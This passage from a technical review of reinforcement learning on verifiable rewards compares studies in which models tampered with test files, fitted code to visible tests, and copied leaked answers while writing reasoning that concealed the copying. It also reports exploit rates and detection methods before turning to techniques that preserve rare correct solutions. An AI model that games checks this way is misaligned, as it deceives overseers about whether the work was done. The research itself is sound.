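A model that writes software may be able to change the tests that decide whether its work is correct. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with the Countdown number game. The model could edit both the problem file and the test file, and it earned a reward if the test passed. The researchers also checked whether the model had solved the original problem, but did not use this in training. They counted a response as a hack if it passed the test without solving the problem. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering with the source of a reward as a special case of reward hacking.

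Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to interfere with the files and six became better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. This was enough to change the outcome for some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ended up hacking on 96% of problems, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked. In some models, the true success rate fell as hacking spread, so they were no longer producing legitimate solutions they could previously find.

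Nearly all the hacks by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took the same form, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as a kind of mode collapse. They also point out that its hacking rate fell from 96% to 85% when they sampled at random instead of always taking the most likely token. This drop is weak evidence of mode collapse, because random sampling should affect a model less when its outputs are more concentrated. But the uniformity of the hacks suggests that a model can settle on one exploit much as it settles on one correct method.

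The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, a monitoring model classed 3% of this model's passing solutions as hacks before any of this training and 38% afterwards. These hacks fitted the code to the visible tests, whereas the model had practised interfering with tests, so it had learned a more general tendency.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models took such shortcuts in longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An honest solution was always available. The harder versions required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. These are the exploit rates for seven of the models:

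| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but only R1-Zero learned mainly through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The gap between them suggests that such training encourages shortcuts, although all of their training after pretraining differed. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for one type of task, which is hard to reconcile with ten instances of six steps each, because a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

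### The four failures compared

In the table below, a perfect verifier is one that the model cannot alter and that never misjudges what it checks.

| Failure | Is the single response bad? | Does one transcript reveal it? | Would a perfect verifier end it? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a learned reward model | Yes, it may be padded, empty or wrong | Usually | Yes | Accuracy and quality |
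| Interfering with the check | Yes, the model has not done the task | Often, if the transcript records every action | Yes | Legitimate solutions |
| Right answer from unsound reasoning | The answer is right but the reasoning is not | Sometimes | Only if it also checks the reasoning | Trust in the working, and perhaps success on new problems |
| Concentration on common correct solutions | No | No | No | Rare methods and some boundary problems |

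Experiments support the last "no" in the column on perfect verifiers. Training favoured proofs that were already common even when He and colleagues used the Lean proof checker. In Countdown, a verifier that tested the original problem would have given no reward for the hacks that Khalifa and colleagues saw. But when Zhou and Li trained a model on the same game with no test files to alter, the model still lost many of its valid solutions.

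Unsound reasoning is harder to classify. A careful reader can spot a Miracle Step, but other shortcuts do not appear in the written reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the correct answers to mathematics problems into the prompts, disguised as problem ID numbers. During training, a model learned to copy these numbers while writing plausible working that did not mention them.

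To detect copying, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did to measure causal importance. A model that was copying could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while one that was solving the problem needed nearly all of it. In one test on maths problems with and without leaked answers, this method identified copied answers almost perfectly, whereas a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full transcripts had an F1 score of only about 0.7.

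Neither approach would detect that a model has come to use fewer methods. A model that solves every handshake problem by multiplying may need all of its written working to reach the answer, and each transcript would show a sound solution.

### What to call it

One could argue that the loss of rare methods is a form of reward hacking, because the reward differs from what the designers wanted. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute reward hacking to rewards that compress many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then receive the same score, as can a common method and a rare one.

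However, the survey's definition of reward hacking does not cover a loss of variety. By that definition, hacking occurs only when training favours responses that score well but are worse by the true objective, and a common correct solution is no worse than a rare one. The survey's classification includes unsound reasoning under outcome-only rewards, but none of its examples is a loss of variety.

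Chen and colleagues mainly use the terms "diversity collapse" and "overtraining". When discussing earlier research, they also present falling entropy in RLVR, alongside reward hacking, as one result of the mismatch between training rewards and true objectives. The two descriptions are compatible, since a reward can be incomplete and developers can also train on it for too long.

Narrower definitions of reward hacking exclude the loss of variety. Khalifa and colleagues say that hacking requires a loophole, and that mathematics tasks graded by answer-matching have almost none because the reward and the true objective nearly coincide. The evidence on unsound reasoning suggests that answer-matching has more loopholes than they claim. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at the reward or the way it is measured. "Specification gaming" is broader and covers any system that satisfies its literal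 instructions but not their purpose. Concentration on common solutions might count as specification gaming if the designers wanted variety, but it does not exploit the verifier.

"Underspecified objective" seems the most accurate description of the loss of correct methods during training, because a model scores the same whether it keeps one correct method or several. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also call outcome-only rewards underspecified, but they mean that these rewards don't depend on how the model reaches its answer.

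"Reward hacking" is a less accurate term for lost problems. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 1% to zero, its expected reward falls too, so the objective does penalise the loss, but only slightly, and the updates fail to prevent it. "Loss of coverage" is a better name because it does not imply that the model exploited anything or that the reward favoured the loss.

### Detection and repair

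When a model exploits a flawed reward, the training reward and the true success rate usually diverge. In Cheng and colleagues' run without an answer check, the learned scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Developers can catch this by independently checking a sample of responses. But when a model narrows to common solutions, the reward and single-try accuracy can rise together, so an ordinary training log shows no sign of a problem.

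To detect narrowing, developers have to sample the same problems repeatedly before and after training. If a model used a method in 5% of its correct responses, a sample of 20 correct responses would not include it 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 would not include it about 5% of the time. Finding problems that the model could occasionally solve before training but no longer can takes hundreds of attempts per problem.

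Reading transcripts catches many exploits but not all. Thaman found that, among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that looked only for such explanations would miss the other 28%, and would find nothing in a model whose only fault was repeating one correct method.

The most effective repairs for interference also don't make solutions more varied, because they remove the reward for cheating but still reward a common method and a rare one equally. Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the checks, restricting access to files and verifying intermediate steps. The success rate barely changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, which kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true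 success rate, about 78%. Penalising detected hacks also worked. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests stopped the hacking but reduced the true success rate to zero.

A penalty for drifting from the base model, such as a KL penalty, could help with both problems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on scores from a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one to stand in for the true reward. The chatbot's score from the larger model fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a penalty that punishes large departures more heavily. A KL penalty can also help preserve rare methods. But the penalty has to be strong enough. Gao and colleagues' model learned to pad its working despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1.

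Remedies for narrowing can also reinforce exploits. Suppose a model uses a common correct method on 60% of its attempts, a rare correct method on 1%, and an exploit that the verifier wrongly accepts on 1%. Outcome-only training gives about 98% of its rewards to correct solutions. If developers add a bonus for rare responses that pass the check, half of the bonuses go to the exploit. They would therefore need to check the verifier for errors before rewarding rarity.

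## Training methods that protect rare solutions

Developers who trust their verifier can protect rare solutions during training by making rare successes count for more, having the model revisit old successes, choosing different problems or giving extra reward for new answers. They can also adjust the model's weights after training.

### Giving rare successes more weight

GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage. The unlikeliness reward, which He and colleagues designed for their Lean prover, takes a little away from the more probable ones. It ranks all G responses in a group by their probability under the current model and sets

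r = R × [1 − β × (G − rank)/G]

where R is the verifier's 1 or 0 and β is 0.25. He and colleagues number the ranks from 1 to G but then describe the most probable response as rank 0. If the count starts at 1, the most probable response loses almost a quarter of its reward and the least probable loses nothing. Starting at 0 lowers every correct response's reward by the same small amount, so the rarer response still earns more.

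Lochab and colleagues use the probabilities themselves instead of ranks. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), maximises

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Here Z is the total probability of a correct response, q describes how the model divides that probability among the correct responses, and u is an even division. The penalty is zero when q is even and grows as the model concentrates on a few responses. In a group with n correct responses, each with GRPO advantage A, response i gets

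n × A × [(1 − τ)/n + τ × v_i / Σ v_j]

where v_i is 1 divided by the response's probability. The total advantage of the correct responses stays the same, but more of it goes to the improbable ones.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each response's reward by the share of responses in the group that reached the same outcome, then runs GRPO as usual. A floor on that share keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

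Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts at the handshake problem, three multiply correctly, one adds correctly and four are wrong. The model is three times as likely to multiply as to add. For the unlikeliness reward, suppose also that the multiplying responses rank 1 to 3 and the adding response ranks 8. With τ at 0.5 for UCPO and no floor for inverse scaling, the advantages are:

| Method | Each multiplying response | The adding response | Each wrong response |
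|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Unlikeliness reward | +0.81 to +0.95 | +1.31 | −0.99 |
| UCPO | +0.83 | +1.50 | −1.00 |
| Inverse probability scaling | +0.26 | +2.32 | −0.77 |

Under GRPO, multiplying gets three times as much total reinforcement as adding. UCPO cuts the ratio to 2.5 to 1.5, and inverse scaling reverses it. Inverse scaling can even discourage correct answers. If six of the eight responses multiply correctly, one adds correctly and one is wrong, each multiplying response gets an advantage of −0.29. In the idealised model that Sinha and colleagues analyse, inverse scaling stops favouring the rarer method once both are equally common. But a language model that makes more mistakes when it adds could lose accuracy before reaching that point.

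These methods also differ in how they measure rarity. The unlikeliness reward and UCPO use the probability of each individual response, so an ordinary method in odd wording can benefit as much as an unusual method. Length makes this worse for UCPO. If two 1,000-token solutions differ by only 0.02 in average log-probability per token, one is about 500 million times as probable as the other. Unless an implementation corrects for length, nearly all of the weight that depends on τ goes to a single response.

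Inverse scaling counts outcomes, so its effect depends on how an outcome is defined. If it is the final answer, every correct response to the handshake problem has the same outcome, 45. The scaling then multiplies all their rewards by the same number, and GRPO cancels that number when it divides by the standard deviation. The method can protect solutions that use addition only if the program or a judge can distinguish them from those that use multiplication.

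He and colleagues tested the unlikeliness reward together with a stronger KL penalty, so the fairest comparison is between two runs with the same penalty and two gradient steps per batch. During one pass over the 9,600 training theorems, the run with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,065 and the run without it proved 8,008. The unchanged base model proved 7,707. The reward also reversed the earlier bias, making rare correct proofs more likely than common ones to gain probability.

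In a larger run with the reward, pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems rose from the base model's 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard theorem-proving test, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. He et al. report slightly lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO at one and two tries.

UCPO's results on mathematics are averages over five tests:

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
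|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The larger models gained coverage with almost no loss of single-try accuracy, while the smallest lost two points. But each of the two AIME contests, with only 30 problems, counts as much in the averages as tests with hundreds. For Qwen2.5-7B, a net gain of six AIME problems accounts for 4.0 points of the 4.8-point increase in coverage. The correct solutions did become more varied. The share of equations that appeared in no other correct response rose from 18.2% to 21.5%.

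Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known set of valid answers. Models trained with inverse scaling recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs and 90% of the valid three-dimensional structures, compared with 16% and 32% for models trained with GRPO. The method also helped a chemical language model find 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 418 for an established method. Recovery rates do not measure how often a single response is valid. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor, and the worst recovered 18%, hardly more than GRPO.

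### Remembering successes

Reweighting works only when a rare success appears in the current group. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove that dependence by storing successes. The first time a model solves a training problem in a new way, their method saves that response in a buffer for the problem. Later responses that use the same solution mode leave the buffer unchanged. At scheduled intervals, the model trains on the stored responses by imitation, with the loss

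L = −(1/M) × Σ log π(e_c | x) / |e_c|

where M is the number of stored modes, e_c is the example of mode c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. If the model has multiplied correctly 500 times and added once, the buffer holds one example of each and gives them equal weight.

The method can be added to different RLVR algorithms. It is called Re:Max when used with MaxRL and Re:Dr when used with Dr. GRPO. It needs no extra rollouts, but requires an extra update on up to 16 stored responses for each problem.

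A rare method has many chances to enter the buffer. In the main experiments, the model produced 128 rollouts for each problem during training. A method whose frequency stayed at 1% would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once in those rollouts, compared with 15% in any one group of 16. One appearance would be enough for the model to keep training on it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Re:Max with eight other methods, including UCPO, two that reward variety within a group (GAPO and SetPO) and one that replays past successes without balancing them by mode (RLEP). They trained a half-billion-parameter model on the easiest level of ModeBench, their benchmark of tasks with several right answers, and repeated each run five times. Averaged over the five domains, Re:Max did better than all eight on both accuracy and diversity. Its pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and its effective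 number of solution modes was 1.9 times as high. Some of the others did well in one domain. GAPO, for example, nearly tripled the effective number of modes in the meal-planning task, but its gains did not extend across the benchmark.

These improvements are large partly because the starting point was weak: this model's Dr. GRPO runs had ended with a single repeated answer to each Python problem. But replay also improved average pass@8 and diversity in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and in the smallest model on two harder levels. On the second level of graph colouring, it raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 under Dr. GRPO, though the model still produced far fewer colourings than the problems allow.

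Part of the benefit comes from replaying successes, whether or not they are balanced. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it, average accuracy across the domains was about the same as with equal weights. Equal weights produced more varied solutions, most clearly in graph colouring, Countdown and meal planning. In graph colouring, the model found about 0.6 more solutions per problem with equal weights, and pass@8 was 6.6 points higher.

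The extra solutions also helped when the task changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model, removed one option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. This is a practical reason to keep a second solution even when the usual one earns full reward.

Replay is harder to use on ordinary mathematics problems, because the verifier has to detect when a solution uses a new mode. A judge model could do this, but if it classified a new wording as a new method, the buffer would fill with near-copies. Pass@8, the main accuracy measure in these experiments, reflects both single-try reliability and coverage, so the 90% gain does not establish a gain in pass@1.

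### Choosing which problems to train on

The methods above change what happens within a problem. Other methods try to preserve coverage by changing which problems the model practises.

Yuan and colleagues proposed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which follows from their argument that practice on a problem adds little coverage once the model has solved it a few times. If m of n rollouts succeed, BBG weights the problem by the expected gain in pass@k from a small increase in its success rate:

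u(m) = k × the product of (n − m + j)/(n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

The experiments used n = 8 and k = 16. With these settings, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 if it has no successes, 2.1 if it has one, 0.66 if it has two and 0.19 if it has three. BBG skips problems with four or more successes because their weight falls below the cut-off of 0.09. When all eight rollouts fail, BBG makes each failed response less likely.

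Yuan and colleagues combined BBG with W-RF, an algorithm that gives successes less weight than failures. They also tried two simpler changes to W-RF, stopping after five passes through the data instead of 20, and skipping problems with at least six successes in eight. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@256 after it:

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
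|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| W-RF, five passes | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| W-RF, skipping six or more successes | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

BBG kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in single-try accuracy, but simple rules such as skipping the easiest problems or stopping training early came close. On Minerva, BBG and skipping the easiest problems differed in pass@256 by less than one problem out of 272. Stopping early, which needs no new algorithm, recovered more than three-quarters of the coverage that W-RF had lost on OlympiadBench. BBG's clearest advantage was on the 2025 AIME, where its pass@256 was 63.3% compared with the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems.

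Nguyen and colleagues, in their work on interference between problems, used an even simpler test of difficulty. Their method, SELF, has the model answer each problem once, always choosing the most likely next token, and skips the problem in training if that answer is right. SELF also reverses the usual KL penalty, using KL(π0 ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π0), where π0 is the base model.

The direction of the KL penalty matters for rare solutions. Suppose the base model uses a method on 1% of its tries and the trained model uses it on 0.01%. Developers usually estimate KL(π ‖ π0) from the trained model's own responses. Only one in 10,000 of those uses the method, so its decline barely affects the estimate. SELF's penalty uses the base model's responses, where the method appears once in 100. The method's term in that penalty is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.0001), or about 0.046, which is a hundred times larger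 in magnitude than its term in the usual penalty.

SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics tests, and better coverage than the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was higher than GRPO's in five combinations and lower in seven, but never by more than 2.2 points. The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were the strongest:

| Test | pass@1: base, GRPO, SELF | Largest k: base, GRPO, SELF |
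|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9%, 28.0%, 25.8% | 81.8%, 84.8%, 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0%, 14.1%, 14.6% | 67.6%, 58.6%, 72.0% |
| MATH-500 | 59.7%, 80.4%, 79.8% | 96.0%, 92.8%, 97.8% |
| Minerva | 11.6%, 29.4%, 30.4% | 66.9%, 60.7%, 71.7% |

These figures are for both changes together, so they do not separate the benefit of harder problems from that of the new penalty.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* chooses problems in almost the opposite way. Its method, per-problem base anchoring (PBA), draws eight responses to each problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem with GRPO. If all eight are wrong, the problem contributes only a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its base. This rule protected about 70% of the training problems. The filter is rough, since it would protect a problem with a 1% success rate 92% of the time,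 but also one with a 10% success rate 43% of the time.

On held-out competition problems, over three runs, PBA averaged 29.0% on pass@1 and 73.0% on pass@256. GRPO averaged 25.1% and 68.3%, and the base model scored 10.2% and 69.1%. If they are right, these figures show that PBA improved both measures, but the earlier doubts about this study's figures also apply here.

The methods differ in how they treat problems on which every rollout fails. BBG gives them the most weight, SELF usually trains on them, and PBA keeps them out of the reward update. The methods aren't quite comparable, because BBG penalises failed responses while GRPO does nothing with a group of eight failures. PBA's anchor therefore often replaces an update of zero, at least early in training. The evidence for practising hard problems is stronger, since it comes from two research groups and several models, but anchoring might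 still help on problems too hard for the model to learn from.

### Why a uniform bonus or penalty is blunter

The usual remedy for a loss of variety is to add the entropy of the model's responses to the objective, but this rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among right ones. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is its reward, so any correct response is e^(1/τ) times as likely as any wrong one.

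Under an entropy bonus, the best policy can favour each correct response over each wrong one and still usually be wrong, because there are far more wrong responses. Suppose a problem has a million possible wrong responses for every correct one. If the bonus's weight, τ, is 0.05, each correct response is about 485 million times as likely as each wrong one, and the best policy is right 99.8% of the time. If τ is 0.10, the factor is only about 22,000 and accuracy drops to 2%. This may be one reason Lochab and colleagues found that entropy bonuses are sensitive to their weight in practice. They also state that the best policy under a small enough bonus gives wrong responses no probability, but according to the formula, that probability only approaches zero as τ does.

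In experiments with UCPO, an entropy bonus raised average pass@64 by 0.2 to 2.1 points over GRPO, while UCPO raised it by 3.5 to 4.8. The entropy bonus also made the equations in correct solutions less varied than GRPO did. A bonus on the advantage of uncertain tokens did much better, and on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it nearly matched UCPO, with a pass@64 of 83.1% against 83.3%. UCPO's lead over the best entropy method is therefore smaller than its lead over GRPO.

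When a KL penalty uses one weight for all problems, a weight strong enough to protect rare solutions on boundary problems, which the base model seldom solves, may hold back learning on easy ones. Concentrating on the usual answer makes the model more reliable on easy problems where that answer is right, and it doesn't reduce coverage there. On boundary problems, the same concentration can suppress the rare correct solutions.

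d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with KL penalties of several strengths. Averaged over three domains, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety gave lower accuracy. But the penalty did better than replay in the Python and meal-planning domains, where the base model was already varied. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety that the base model has, whereas replay can preserve only what the model happens to find. Which is better therefore depends on the base model as much as on the algorithm.

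### Rewarding new answers

Song and colleagues reward the model for reaching final answers that it has seldom given before. If it has given answer a to problem x a total of N times during training, the bonus is proportional to

b = min(1, 1/√N)

Counting answers is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even over many samples. The number of possible written solutions, by contrast, is almost unlimited. Song and colleagues excluded the answer's tokens from the update to stop a model from earning the bonus by ending its usual reasoning with an unusual number.

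This bonus helped models solve more of their training problems but did not reliably improve test results. The researchers suspect that it encouraged models to return to wrong answers they had already tried. Subtracting a constant from the bonus works better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus if the model has given it fewer than four times and a penalty if it has given it more than four times. The method turns the bonus off when every response in a group is correct, because it would otherwise soon penalise right answers.

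Song and colleagues also tried penalising repetition within a group:

b = −(number of other responses with the same answer) / n

If five of eight responses to the handshake problem give 90, two give 45 and one gives 50, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0 before scaling. The verifier still rewards only 45, but the penalty trains the model to vary its wrong answers.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained three times with each method and tested on four sets of competition problems. Both the version with the constant and the one with the repetition penalty beat GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32. The constant gave the best peak results, while the repetition penalty kept more coverage at higher values of k by the end of training. However, tests with at most 32 tries give little evidence about problems that a model solves once in several hundred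 tries.

The repetition penalty increased variety only on problems the model had not yet solved. On these, the Qwen model trained with the penalty gave 5.4 different answers in eight tries, compared with 4.8 after GRPO. On solved problems, both gave about 2.3. This pattern fits the method's purpose, which is to find missing answers. The penalty does not directly encourage a second route to the same answer, because a response that adds the handshakes and one that multiplies them both end in 45.

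### Blending with an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has already trained a model can try to recover lost variety by averaging its weights with those of an earlier checkpoint:

blended weights = (1 − α) × final weights + α × earlier weights

He and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of blending reduced the loss of coverage in models trained repeatedly on their own correct solutions.

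Zhou and Li applied it to their Countdown model, which had mostly stopped starting on certain solutions but could often still finish them. Blending only the later layers with an earlier checkpoint raised solution coverage by 37% with no loss in pass@1. This needed no further training, and it supports their view that some of the missing solutions were dormant rather than erased. But the recovery was far from complete, since a 37% rise from the final model's coverage of 0.111 would bring it to about 0.15, less than half of the 0.337 it had reached partway through training. The method also requires the developer to have kept a suitable checkpoint.

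### Preserving solutions and finding new ones

Most of these methods can protect only solutions that the model already produces. An approach that the model uses once in 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of appearing in the 128 rollouts that Re:Max draws for each problem, and UCPO and inverse scaling cannot reweight a response that never appears. PBA is explicitly meant to preserve what the base model can do. BBG and the bonuses for new answers go further by pushing the model away from its usual failures, but neither supplies an approach that the base model lacks. Solutions from a teacher are a more direct remedy for that.

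Nearly all the language models in these experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and were used for mathematics, formal proofs or puzzles. The researchers also used different base models, test sets and values of k, so their reported gains cannot be ranked. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared several methods directly, but on tasks built to have many valid answers, which favours methods that keep track of them.

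More variety is not always better. UCPO aims to spread probability evenly over correct responses, which gives a long, clumsy solution as much probability as a short, clear one. D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that counting solution modes does not measure the value of the extra ones. A model that multiplies on every standard handshake problem may simply have learned which method suits those problems.

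These methods offer little to someone who asks once and wants a reliable answer, and they may lower accuracy by a point or two. Yuan and colleagues note that BBG may be undesirable for this reason. On MATH-500, GRPO led BBG by 77.5% to 75.6% with one try, and the two were practically level with two. BBG led by 86.3% to 84.6% with four tries and stayed ahead at every larger number tested, up to 256. That lead is useful only to someone who can check the answers and pick out a correct one.
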